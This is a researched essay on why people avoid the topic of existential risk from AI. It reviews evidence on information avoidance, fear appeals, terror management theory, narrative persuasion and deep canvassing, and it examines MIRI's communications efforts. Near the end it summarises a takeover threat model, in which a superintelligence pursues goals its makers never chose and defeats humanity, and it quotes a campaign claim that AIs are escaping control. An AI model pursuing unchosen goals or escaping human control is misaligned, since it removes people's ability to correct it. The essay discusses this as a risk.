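# Communicating existential risk from AI to people who would rather not engage

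## Why people turn away from the subject, and how persuasion is measured

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most versions of the argument concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. If a company built such a system without being able to control its goals, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, and some of those closest to the work put the odds high. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, according to *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026), an essay on a blog about investor behaviour.

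Advocates who want governments to slow or regulate AI need the public to care. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a web page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that campaigners can do nothing about the danger unless they get people to take it seriously and act. As Wiggins observes, claims that AI might end humanity are now part of ordinary public debate, yet the reaction is far weaker than one would expect if a new kind of power station carried the same odds. Observers often call this apathy, but the word covers both not caring and not acting, whatever the cause, and the causes vary considerably.

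Advocates may hope to change concern, salience or mobilization. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Mobilization is public action such as signing a petition, contacting a representative, donating or protesting. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is very worrying, leave it off a list of the country's main problems, and never write to anyone about it. In experiments from 1982, cited in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), media exposure changed which issues people thought about without changing their views on those issues. Readers of AI polls, including those from autumn 2026, therefore need to check which of these outcomes each poll measured.

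### Discomfort and effort

Engaging with existential risk from AI is uncomfortable because the subject is the death of everyone, including the listener's children. It also takes effort, because the arguments are technical and take hours to follow. Avoidance means turning away from information for either reason, even when it is free and relevant.

PauseAI sorts the difficulties of engaging with existential risk from AI into four groups: raising the subject in conversation, believing the claim, following the arguments and acting on them. People who raise the subject risk ridicule, and professionals fear for their reputations. The claim contradicts comforting assumptions, such as that capable people are in charge and that one's children will grow old, and it is easier to suppose that the scientists giving the warning want money or attention. The field's jargon makes the arguments hard for newcomers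 to follow. People who understand and believe the warning may feel as if they had been diagnosed with cancer, with a problem too big for them and nothing they can do about it.

This is a campaigner's account of the public. It assumes the danger is real, and so treats almost every doubt as a symptom of bias. The same biases would equally explain why people ignore a false warning. PauseAI partly concedes this. It notes that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed, and asks its supporters to be patient with people who reason from that record.

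Discomfort and effort have firmer support in research on other subjects. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews work in economics and psychology, using a narrower definition than the one above. Avoidance is "active" only if people know that the information exists and would decline it even if getting it took no money or effort. Someone who skips an article to save time and attention falls outside this definition. Researchers can separate the two cases by making the information free and easy to get, then seeing who still refuses it. In one experiment described in the review, 5% of participants gave up $10 rather than learn whether they carried herpes simplex virus 1, and 16% did so for virus 2, which most of them considered more serious. Saving effort cannot explain why they gave up money to avoid the result. Fear, however, does not explain every case in which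 people go without information. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result, and fewer than a quarter of these said that they had been afraid to hear it.

A person who closes an article on AI and extinction after reading the headline might be avoiding effort or avoiding discomfort, and the remedies differ. A shorter, plainer article takes less effort to read, but it doesn't reduce the discomfort and may increase it.

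The best figures on how common avoidance is come from medicine. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 564,497 people in 25 countries and estimated that 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. The rate was 24% for diabetes, which patients can manage, and about 40% for Huntington's disease and Alzheimer's disease, which have no cure. This suggests that people turn away more when knowing would not help them, though the Alzheimer's figure rests on three studies and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 81%. People who felt overloaded by information tended to avoid it more (a correlation of 0.26, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one), while those with more confidence in their own ability to manage (−0.28) or more trust in the medical system (−0.25) tended to avoid it less. Most of the studies were observational,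 so the causes could run in either direction. *Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic* reported a survey from the pandemic in which distress caused by information was the strongest predictor of avoiding it, but distress and the other predictors together accounted for only 18% of the differences between people.

These rates do not carry over to extinction from AI, which is collective and in dispute, whereas a test result is personal and usually settles the matter. The subject may not even frighten most people. Wiggins argues that even a high probability stirs little emotion when the danger feels abstract and remote, and that many people see AI as a benign thing that makes everyday life a little easier. PauseAI likewise notes that a superintelligent machine triggers none of the instincts that heights or large animals do. If this is right, many of those who do nothing feel no dread to protect themselves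 from, and a soothing message would not address the reason for their inaction.

### Reasons for leaving the subject alone

People may also have considered the subject, if only briefly, and decided that it does not deserve their time. The most direct evidence for this is no longer recent. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to respond to the statement and explain their answers, and 31.2% disagreed.

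Among those who disagreed, 36% wrote that other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change or the risks that the statement itself had mentioned. Others did not believe that AI would cause extinction (23.4%), thought that it was not yet a threat (21.6%), wrote that humans would keep it under control (8.8%), or pointed to its benefits (8.8%). Only 2.9% brought up science fiction. This is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's description of ridicule as a standard first response, though people may laugh at an idea in conversation and still answer a questionnaire about it seriously.

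The most common objection was partly to the wording. Rethink Priorities noted that a person who ranks nuclear war above AI has rejected the comparison but might still support regulating AI. Younger respondents raised other priorities more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), but this difference comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample. "Not yet" is now the most outdated of these answers because it was a judgement about the systems of 2023. It also depends on the unstated premise that there will be time to respond once the threat is visible, and the survey did not establish how many people believed that.

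Rethink Priorities warned that people may make up their stated reasons afterwards to explain a reaction that has other causes. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to the 59% who agreed. A respondent who says that climate change comes first has at least given a reason that an advocate could answer, and that answer would need to differ from a message meant to calm a frightened person.

Even true avoidance can be sensible. Golman and colleagues point out that people at risk of a genetic disorder may live happily until symptoms appear, and they count that happiness as a legitimate part of welfare. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* (2025) similarly notes that, in cases of serious illness, clinicians sometimes mistake a way of coping for denial. Someone who cannot change how companies build AI could reason the same way. But if everyone does, nobody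 presses for the measures that might reduce the risk, and each person's choice to look away leaves the others worse off.

### Fear and efficacy

A fear appeal tries to persuade by describing a threat. Most warnings about extinction are fear appeals, whether or not their writers think of them that way. The theory campaigners most need here is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Witte published in 1992 to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail.

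In the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how severe the threat is and whether it could happen to them. *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging* (2026) gives the example of people who know that PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals, harm health but believe that their own water is clean. Because they don't feel threatened themselves, they don't go on to consider a response. People who do feel threatened then judge efficacy, which is the belief that a response would work (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). If they judge efficacy to be high, they act against the danger, which is called "danger control". If they judge it to be low, they turn to "fear control", managing their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

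A warning about AI and extinction closely fits the second description. The threat is extremely severe and applies to everyone, but it is unclear what an ordinary reader could do about it. The model therefore predicts that a reader who believes the warning will often behave like one who does not care.

Researchers have tested the model in meta-analyses. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) concluded that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when paired with high-efficacy messages and produced the most defensiveness when paired with low-efficacy ones. The main meta-analysis since then, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants and compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was d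 = 0.29, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. An effect of this size places the average person in the frightened group above about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included an efficacy statement and 0.21 for those without one.

Fear appeals without efficacy messages worked less well, but they still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average, which counts against the common advice that frightening people is counterproductive. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, high levels of fear worked no better than moderate levels (d = −0.05). On this evidence, making a moderately frightening account of extinction more frightening is unlikely to make it more persuasive.

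Several features of these studies limit how far their findings apply to campaigns about AI. The participants were on average 23 years old, and more than half of the samples were university students, for whom the effect was 0.34, against 0.14 for the general population (the intervals overlap, so the gap may be chance). Most of the topics were health-related, such as smoking, sexual health and vaccination, and only 13 samples concerned the environment or society. The choice of topics especially affects the efficacy result. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) explain in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* that people who get no efficacy information fall back on their experience and prior beliefs. A smoker who reads a warning without an efficacy statement already knows that people quit and that quitting helps. People have little such experience with AI, and may well already believe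 that nothing an individual does makes any difference. The absence of backfire in health campaigns is therefore only weak evidence that AI warnings without efficacy information would not backfire.

Bigsby and Albarracín also separated two kinds of efficacy information that earlier reviews had mostly combined. Across 158 comparisons, fear appeals had more influence when they included information that the recommended response works (response efficacy), but information that the audience could carry it out (self-efficacy) made no difference. This is awkward for advocates because self-efficacy information is easier to supply. They can tell people that writing to a legislator takes two minutes, but hardly anyone can show that the letter would reduce the risk of extinction, as a doctor can show that a tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus.

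The evidence in this literature is weakest on behaviour. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) found six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In those six, the effect of threat depended on efficacy, as the model predicts. A later review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

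### Reminders of death

Terror management theory offers another explanation of why talk of extinction might repel people. Humans know they will die, and the theory holds that they cope with this knowledge by holding on to a culture and its values, which promise some meaning beyond survival. A reminder of death, called mortality salience in this literature, should therefore make people defend their worldview more firmly. If so, a message about the end of humanity could strengthen whatever listeners already believed, including that technology is good or that alarmists are cranks.

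The classic test asked Americans to think about either their own death or something else, and then to judge two essay writers, one for and one against the United States. Those who had thought about death showed a stronger preference for the pro-American writer. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt by 21 American laboratories to repeat this with more than 2,200 participants. About half used a protocol that the organizers had developed with the original researchers' advice, and the rest designed their own. Neither group found the effect. One of the original researchers had objected to the timing, because the data came from the months around the 2016 presidential election, when American patriotism may have been unusual. That objection does not apply to other failures to find the effect, such as those described in *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and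 Timko, 2023).

Researchers disagree about how much of terror management theory holds up. *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) applied several statistical corrections to more than 600 studies and got conflicting results. It concluded that some effects are probably real, that many of the published ones may be spurious, and that future replications should expect a correlation of about 0.18. *R.I.P Terror Management* (Replication Index, 2025) is harsher, suggesting that the same review may finally discredit the theory. One component has held up in a rigorous test across 22 laboratories. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) found that people think of death-related words more readily after writing about their own death. It did not test whether they then defend their worldview.

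Research on fear appeals provides a further test of terror management theory. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, 89 of the 248 samples used messages that mentioned death, and none of the predictions they derived from the theory held. It is reasonable to assume that a message about extinction makes people think about dying, but there is little evidence that this is why they reject it. Campaign advice based on that explanation deserves less confidence than advice based on efficacy. This matters for the Seismic Foundation, which uses theories of this kind to choose what to say first.

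### Stories

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs or attitudes caused by following a story. The standard explanation is that stories reduce resistance. When people notice that somebody is trying to persuade them, they start composing counterarguments. A reader or viewer absorbed in a plot, a state researchers call transportation, is paying attention to what happens next and is less inclined to argue. Attachment to a character works in a similar way because it creates trust, according to Oschatz and Marker (2020) in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*. Stories may also reach people who would never open an argument, because people seek out entertainment, and this second possible advantage matters more for avoidance.

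The largest meta-analysis, by Rahmani and colleagues, covers 77 comparisons from randomized experiments with film, television and radio, with 24,380 participants in all. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories shifted attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations, beliefs by 0.32, intentions by 0.30 and behaviour by 0.21. Effects measured weeks or months later were about as large as immediate ones. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016), an earlier synthesis, found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, which convert to effects of roughly the same size.

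These averages are close to the 0.29 for fear appeals, but they obscure differences that are relevant to AI. Few studies measured how important people thought an issue was, and the effect on that outcome was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence on whether stories make an issue seem more important. Stories worked best at reducing prejudice against groups such as immigrants or people with HIV, where sympathy for a character is close to the goal itself, but human extinction has no such character to represent it. The medium may also matter. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 health studies and found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones, with an overall correlation of only 0.063.

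Researchers have not settled whether a story persuades better than a plain argument with the same content. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had a stronger effect on attitudes and intentions, both immediately and after a delay. Rahmani and colleagues found a slight advantage for stories that could be due to chance. Each analysis included only 14 studies or comparisons. If the second result is right, stories help mainly by getting people to read or watch in the first place, and experiments that assign people to do so cannot measure that effect.

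### What a poll, a survey or an experiment can show

A poll records what a sample of people say at one moment. If the sampling is good, it can show how many people are concerned, and repeated polls can show a trend but not its cause. If worry about AI rises in the month a film comes out, the film may be the cause, but so may other news from that month.

A pre-post survey asks the same people the same questions before and after a message. Each person serves as their own baseline, which brings the survey closer to measuring the message's effect, but without a comparison group researchers can't separate that effect from other influences. People who have just watched an advocate's video can guess which answer the survey's sponsor wants. Answering a question about extinction once may also change how people answer it the second time. And if people who disliked the message drop out before the second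 round, the average rises even though nobody has changed their mind.

A randomized experiment separates the effect of a message from most other influences by giving the message to some participants, chosen by chance, and something else to the rest. Both groups live through the same news and answer the same questions, so a difference larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the message. However, participants who saw the message may be giving the answers they think the researchers want. The result also applies only to what the researchers measured, which is usually answers given minutes later.

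Even a well-run experiment can miss the people this subject is about. Most persuasion studies use forced exposure, in which participants receive a message they might have skipped in ordinary life. They have agreed to take part, often for pay, and they read what appears on the screen. This design removes the behaviour that needs explaining, which is people's choice not to read the message.

The error could go in either direction. People who avoid the subject may be easier to persuade than others, because the arguments are new to them, or harder, because payment stops only one kind of avoidance. Golman and colleagues describe several other kinds that are still possible when someone has the page in front of them, such as ignoring it or finding reasons to discount it. In an old experiment they cite, participants listened to speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers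 pressed it less for a speech linking smoking to cancer than for one denying the link. The study setting may also inflate the effect. Rahmani and colleagues report larger effects in laboratory and online studies than in field studies, and cite work in which the same story had a stronger effect under laboratory-like conditions.

A message's effect on public opinion also depends on how many people it reaches. If a film moves its viewers by 0.3 standard deviations, about the average for narratives, and one person in twenty watches it, opinion in the whole population moves by 0.015 standard deviations, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A duller message that moved its readers by 0.05 but reached half the population would have a larger effect, 0.025.

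Researchers can partly account for people who avoid the subject by offering a message to a random group, then comparing everyone in that group, including those who declined to read it, with everyone who received no offer. This measures the effect of trying to reach people. Researchers can also ask participants in advance whether they would choose to read such a message, randomly assign it regardless of their answers, and compare its effect on the willing and the reluctant. Both designs need large samples and still miss anyone who sees the word "extinction" in the invitation and declines to take the survey.

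## A former teacher writes about apathy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Outside a study, people aren't paid to read a warning about extinction, so only the writing can keep those who avoid the subject reading. Mitch Howe tried to reach such readers in late 2024. He had taught for nineteen years before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Communications in Hard Mode*, his essay for MIRI's blog and the discussion forum LessWrong, treats apathy as the main obstacle to a sensible response to AI. It is an example of personal voice, in which a named individual speaks of their own doubts, feelings and reasons.

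### MIRI's turn to the public

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but later decided this was wrong. From about 2003 the organization worked on how to build such systems without causing a catastrophe. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought their latest research effort had largely failed. MIRI then began to scale back its technical research and in 2023 started moving towards communications and governance, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*. It announced the new priorities in January 2024.

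Pessimism about the research was one reason for the change. The other was that the public was more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. It was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and MIRI's staff were surprised at how reasonable many non-specialists' first reactions were. An article can attract many interested readers even if most people never open it, so this response is compatible with the apathy that the essay discusses.

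Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, explained the new approach in May 2024 in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Policymakers were the main audience, but MIRI also needed to reach the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She declined, partly because she thought audiences were "numb to politics as usual" and knew when someone was manipulating them. On this view, people stop listening because they are used to spin, and a blunt speaker might regain their attention.

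Howe wrote in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that he arrived in late April 2024 as one of two new writers. He begins his essay by saying that he was a high school English teacher six months earlier, and he promises more experiments in 2025, which dates the essay to the last months of 2024. He offered it as an early example of those experiments and as a partial apology for how little public writing MIRI's supporters had seen from the enlarged team.

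### Apathy as an adversary

Howe writes about Apathy as a person, calling her the nemesis he used to fight every day in class. He uses the name for indifference about how AI turns out, acceptance of whatever happens, the belief that nobody can do anything, and the assumption that some responsible adults will deal with it. This lets him attack inaction without directly attacking the reader, who can side with him against Apathy.

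It also merges attitudes that have little in common. Someone who believes that nothing can be done may care a great deal, and so may someone who trusts the government to handle the problem. The list also leaves out people who have considered the argument and found it weak, and people who put climate change first, as many of the dissenters in the Rethink Priorities survey did. Howe is less gentle in other passages. She writes that Apathy is "Lazy's child" and would rather save face than speak up, and she describes the people who resist Apathy as the adults. An undecided reader could easily take this as a scolding.

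He admits that he "almost looked away" when MIRI advertised the job. For years he had taken an easy pride in being ready to answer a call that he was sure would never come. The admission puts him on a level with his readers, because he nearly failed to make the effort he asks of them. He connects it to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which the jurors come close to acquitting an innocent man but convict him.

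Howe, however, had believed the warning about AI for about two decades, and he nearly avoided only the job application. He had donated to MIRI's predecessor and volunteered for it before he signed his first teaching contract, and he had made sure that his students and coworkers knew at least one person who was openly alarmed about AI. His story is about going from belief to action, so it is less useful for a person who has never been willing to think about the subject.

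Howe also supposes that readers have felt the same pull ("I think we all have"). AI is exciting, he says, and giving in would be easier and probably more fun while it lasted. Including himself and his colleagues makes the essay less accusatory. His claim is plausible for LessWrong's readers, many of whom have worried about AI for years. But someone who thinks of AI as a convenient way to write emails has felt no such pull, because they have never felt a duty to resist.

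Howe ends the essay by asking readers to look hard at the AI problem for a while, then take the "slightly awkward, slightly emotional, slightly effortful step" of telling friends and colleagues what they see. Duleba's strategy had already included much the same request to insiders. Howe adds an honest description of how this might feel, and he doesn't ask for a career or a donation. Almost anyone could do it, so the request scores well on self-efficacy. He gives much less reason to think that it would work, and response efficacy was the kind of information that made a difference in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis.

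One reader replied that they had been telling people for over a decade that AI would probably kill everyone. They had told their family first, then two sets of colleagues and several groups of friends, and nobody had mocked them so far. Their family agreed with the arguments but didn't start donating or calling senators, though they occasionally asked how the odds were looking. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates fairly well how people can be concerned about a risk without acting on it.

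### Bringing the fear to the surface

Howe explained the theory behind the essay in a comment on LessWrong, after a reader asked how to communicate when it is so much easier for people not to listen. He replied that apathy is a defence against both spending effort and feeling emotional discomfort. He had seen the same defence in people asked to give to charities that relieve human misery, and in students who had previously struggled badly with a subject.

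As a teacher, he had worked on both. He tried to keep class from feeling like work most days, and he encouraged low-stakes experiments so that failing could be fun. He knew he had succeeded when students tried the advanced kinds of writing he had modelled and stopped rewriting the same basic essay they had learned in middle school.

Howe recommended the tactic of "therapeutic empathy", which he associated with good teachers and, he imagined, relationship counsellors. It begins with a human connection, which helps bring the feared pain to the surface. The person then finds that they can endure the pain, and instead of spending energy keeping it away, they can work on the problem that caused it. Howe thought this was much harder to do in writing, though he counted his remark about everyone feeling Apathy's pull as a small attempt.

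The theory fits part of the research on avoidance. People do sometimes refuse free information because they expect it to hurt, and in the medical studies those who felt more able to cope tended to avoid less. But Howe's evidence comes from his own classroom, where he had advantages that an essayist lacks. He saw his students for months, could tell from a face or a half-finished paragraph whether somebody was bored or frightened, and could change the next day's lesson. Attendance was also compulsory for the whole school year, so students might stop trying but rarely left. A reader can leave after one sentence, before any connection exists.

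The fears also differ. A student who dreads writing badly can write something bad and find that nothing terrible happens, so the exaggerated fear shrinks. Someone who seriously considers that AI may kill their children won't find that the fear was exaggerated, at least if MIRI is right about the danger. They may find that they can hold the thought and still get on with their day, which is worth something. In Howe's final step, they are then free to work on the problem. But his students had an essay to work on, and most members of the public have no comparable task. Without one, a message that brings up the fear may leave people frightened, and according to the extended parallel process model, they will then push the fear away again.

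### Warmth and credibility

MIRI's own standards, of which Howe lists seven, made this kind of writing difficult. The team speaks plainly, even if that makes it look less respectable. It says only what it believes and labels its guesses, avoids arguments it knows are weak, and asks for exactly what it thinks is necessary, without bargaining. It doesn't hide its intentions or rely on complicated chains of reactions. It also doesn't write for applause, and it keeps party politics out of its work.

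Howe found these rules hardest to follow when writing for people unwilling to work through dense passages. Such readers, he said, are not used to writers who follow them. When MIRI's prose is friendly and engaging, they may conclude that somebody is trying to charm them or sell them something, discount the claims as they would an advertisement's, and look for hidden motives. Plain, cold writing avoids this suspicion but loses the readers. In his comment he added that people in intellectual culture tend to assume nobody can be impartial about something they have feelings about. He proposed keeping emotion out of finding out what is true and allowing some warmth when asking the world to respond.

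Howe also wrote that MIRI was "barely in the persuasion business at all", because it was only showing people the facts as it understood them. That is hard to accept when MIRI's stated objective was to convince governments to shut down an industry, and when the essay itself has a villain, a confession and a closing appeal. Howe uses these devices honestly, since he appears to believe everything he says, but readers who notice them and become wary are right that he wants something.

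The team disagreed about what would work. According to Howe's recap, MIRI's senior staff knew from long experience the many ways clever people go wrong with its arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group often doubted that the other's approach would succeed. By spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that these differences were a major obstacle to publishing anything. She held long conversations with people with varying exposure to the AI problem, and Joe Rogero, the other new writer, tried out services for rapid message testing. Howe reports that these efforts had "some success" and produced some new hypotheses that still needed testing.

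Howe's answer to the conflict was to let individuals speak. With more personal voices, MIRI could try more approaches while the writers owned their "inevitable errors as individuals". This protects the institution, because he is then responsible for any clumsy or overexcited paragraph. It is less clear that this reassures readers. A feeling may be more believable when it comes from a named person with a past, but a stranger to the field who reads the essay on MIRI's website will probably take it as MIRI's view regardless of who signed it.

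### A series and a newsroom

By April 2025 MIRI had turned the idea into a regular format, the Single Author Series. Each piece carries a notice that it represents the beliefs of its named authors and not necessarily those of everyone at MIRI. Two of the early pieces responded to coverage of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and criticized AI companies' safety frameworks. The author of the first begins by admitting to being annoyed, so some of the personal manner survived, but only people already following AI would look up these subjects.

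In May 2026, part of the communications team launched AI StopWatch, a Substack news site meant for everyone else. In *Against the AI Framing Multiverse*, Howe explains the site with another lesson from school: the student most likely to speak up in class is the one who did the reading. He wanted a site he could recommend to his mother, his congressional representative and journalists outside the field.

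Howe thinks the trouble with ordinary coverage is that the articles rest on incompatible assumptions. On a single day a reader may read that AI will take every job and that it is a useless scam. Over six months he and his colleagues collected about 3,400 articles, videos and other items, and he had the AI model Claude identify up to four unstated assumptions in each and group them by week. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026, pieces that treated AI as an existential risk briefly became more common, but pieces calling such fears dangerous or a marketing trick soon outnumbered them. Howe warns that the method is crude. Still, it suggests that people may also disengage because they cannot make sense of the subject, a cause his essay had left out.

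To reduce the effort required of readers, the site publishes two to five short posts a day, with little jargon, and an evening digest also available as a ten-to-twenty-minute podcast. Howe values the podcast because a surprising number of people in the target audience can't bring themselves to read news regularly but already listen to podcasts. To reduce or at least delay discomfort, the site covers jobs, robots, privacy and AI "slop" as well as extinction. MIRI says in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (June 2026) that it hopes this broader coverage will make readers new to extinction risk more inclined to engage with its view of the long term.

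A daily digest also restores the repeated contact that the classroom had and the essay lacked. A subscriber who hears the same few people discuss the news for months may come to trust them. But people choose to subscribe, and the tagline, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction", makes the subject clear from the start. Neither Howe nor MIRI says how many people read or listen, or how many of them were new to the subject.

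### Coming to care in four phases

A newcomer to AI safety gave a different account of apathy in a 2026 LessWrong post whose title asked readers to make its author care about existential risk. The author grew up apathetic and describes coming to care in four phases. In the first, a person has never heard of existential risk and would dismiss it as something like a conspiracy theory or a cult. In the second, they get past this reaction and read or watch many explanations of how AI could destroy humanity. In the third, they feel some urgency and can talk about the subject comfortably. In the fourth, they work or volunteer on it. Caring and engagement reinforce each other, so each phase makes the next more likely.

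To get from the first phase to the second, people have to stumble on something accessible and entertaining, preferably tied to a feeling they already have, such as worry about their jobs. AI StopWatch is an attempt to provide this. To get from the second to the third, they need to make a sustained effort of their own, which courses can support, and overcome the shame of caring about something speculative that other people find strange. The last step, which the author was in the middle of taking, seemed to require mainly time and patience.

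The second phase is the biggest problem for Howe's theory. The author found the arguments well written and logically sound but felt nothing. A hot apartment during a record European June made the author anxious about climate change at once, while extinction from AI remained an abstract thought experiment. In Howe's theory, apathetic people must bring a painful feeling to the surface before they can think clearly. The author was already thinking clearly and had no such feeling, which is closer to Wiggins's description of the public, so therapeutic empathy would have had little to address.

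The two writers also give conflicting advice. The newcomer recommends a good amount of self-censorship with people in the first two phases, whereas MIRI's rules forbid mincing words. The newcomer may be right about what keeps a stranger in the conversation, and Duleba about what keeps their trust once they learn what the speaker really thinks. The two accounts can't settle the question, because both come from people who ended up working on AI risk or moving towards it, and those who stopped at the first phase have no reason to write about it on LessWrong. A commenter there thought that both the newcomer and the campaigners had skipped a step, because many people outside the field still think AI is useless and would find a warning about it no more believable than one about murderous toys.

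In November 2026 MIRI tried to evoke the feeling first. It launched a campaign with an agency called Don't Panic, built around a short emotional film, with plans for cinema screenings and outdoor advertising in New York. The website, *Do not accept*, imitates a page of terms and conditions. It lists things that AI companies have signed visitors up for, beginning with "our AIs are already escaping our control", and tells visitors they don't have to accept them. The speaker is an imaginary company, so the personal voice of Howe's essay is absent.

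In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) objected that the film makes people feel bad about human extinction, which they already thought was bad, and that they are then asked to oppose superintelligence without being told how it leads to extinction. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, replied that films such as *The Terminator* have already made the connection familiar, and that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments later. rcc agreed about the order but thought that most people, who know AI through bad helpdesk chatbots, would not connect it with *The Terminator*. If rcc is right, the film will mostly move people who already connected superintelligence with extinction.

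### Evidence from doorstep conversations

No published test shows that Howe's essay, or writing like it, moves people who avoid the subject. The responses under it on LessWrong came from people who were already interested. One commenter reported giving MIRI $500, but was also drafting a public statement on AI risk and sending it to advocacy groups. MIRI has not required such tests for its work. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it defended trying a range of unusual projects that each had a small chance of success, "without exhaustive justification of each one".

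The nearest good evidence comes from deep canvassing, a method that some progressive activist groups have used to change minds on subjects such as immigration and transgender rights. A canvasser knocks on a door, asks the voter's opinion and listens without judging it. The canvasser then asks about the voter's experiences and tells a personal story in return, often an uncomfortable one. Together they look for a value they share. A conversation takes about ten minutes. The method closely resembles therapeutic empathy, with the important difference that the voter does much of the talking.

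Political scientists have tested it in preregistered, randomized field experiments. In three of these, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places across the United States. The first experiment was about unauthorized immigrants. Voters' attitudes did not change when canvassers used arguments alone. When canvassers added a nonjudgmental exchange of stories to the same conversation, hostile attitudes fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. This supports Howe's belief that connection can do something argument can't, but the effect is small. The average voter who had the fuller conversation ended up more favourable than about 53% of the comparison group.

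Results from other trials are similar. Across six experiments on transgender people, immigration and abortion, the effects ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, with four close to 0.1. The largest came from the earliest trial, which also had the smallest sample, 429 people. Two studies of hostility between supporters of opposing parties found effects of about 0.3. Researchers have since applied the method to prison policy, in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, because attempts to inform the public about it rarely succeed and talk of racism often provokes a backlash.

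Nearly all of this concerns how people regard other people. A voter who remembers being treated as an outsider can apply the memory to an immigrant, but few people have an experience that prepares them to think about superintelligence. The trials also measured attitudes among voters who opened the door and talked, so they too leave out people who would not engage at all. The effect also seems to depend on an exchange, and although an essayist can show vulnerability, they cannot ask a reader a question and wait for the answer.

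Deep canvassing is therefore weak evidence for Howe's essay and somewhat better evidence for the conversations it asks readers to have. Friends and colleagues already have the relationship that a writer has to create, and a conversation is harder to leave than a web page. Even so, Howe asks people to tell their friends what they see, whereas canvassers begin by asking what the other person thinks. Duleba's request to find out what questions friends have and where they get stuck is closer to the tested method. Nobody has run the trial with AI as the subject. It would not be cheap, since the canvassers in the three experiments averaged only about thirty voters each, but it could use the same design. One group would hear the arguments, another would have the same conversation with an exchange of personal stories added, and researchers would ask both groups months later whether they had thought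 about the subject since or done anything about it.

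## A book with a blunt title: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

While Howe was looking for a friendlier voice, two of his senior colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, were writing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In its newsletter, MIRI called the book its major attempt to warn policymakers and the general public.

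The book's argument begins with how companies make AI, Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare. Engineers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to pursue goals its makers never chose, to have little use for humans, and to win any conflict with them. They want governments to ban further progress by treaty, monitor AI chips and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres of a state that refuses to comply.

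Yudkowsky and Soares kept the book to about 60,000 words. In *Resources for Introduction*, they say they wrote it to stand on its own and put background and answers to further questions in a large online supplement, which spares most readers some effort.

### The case for saying the worst plainly

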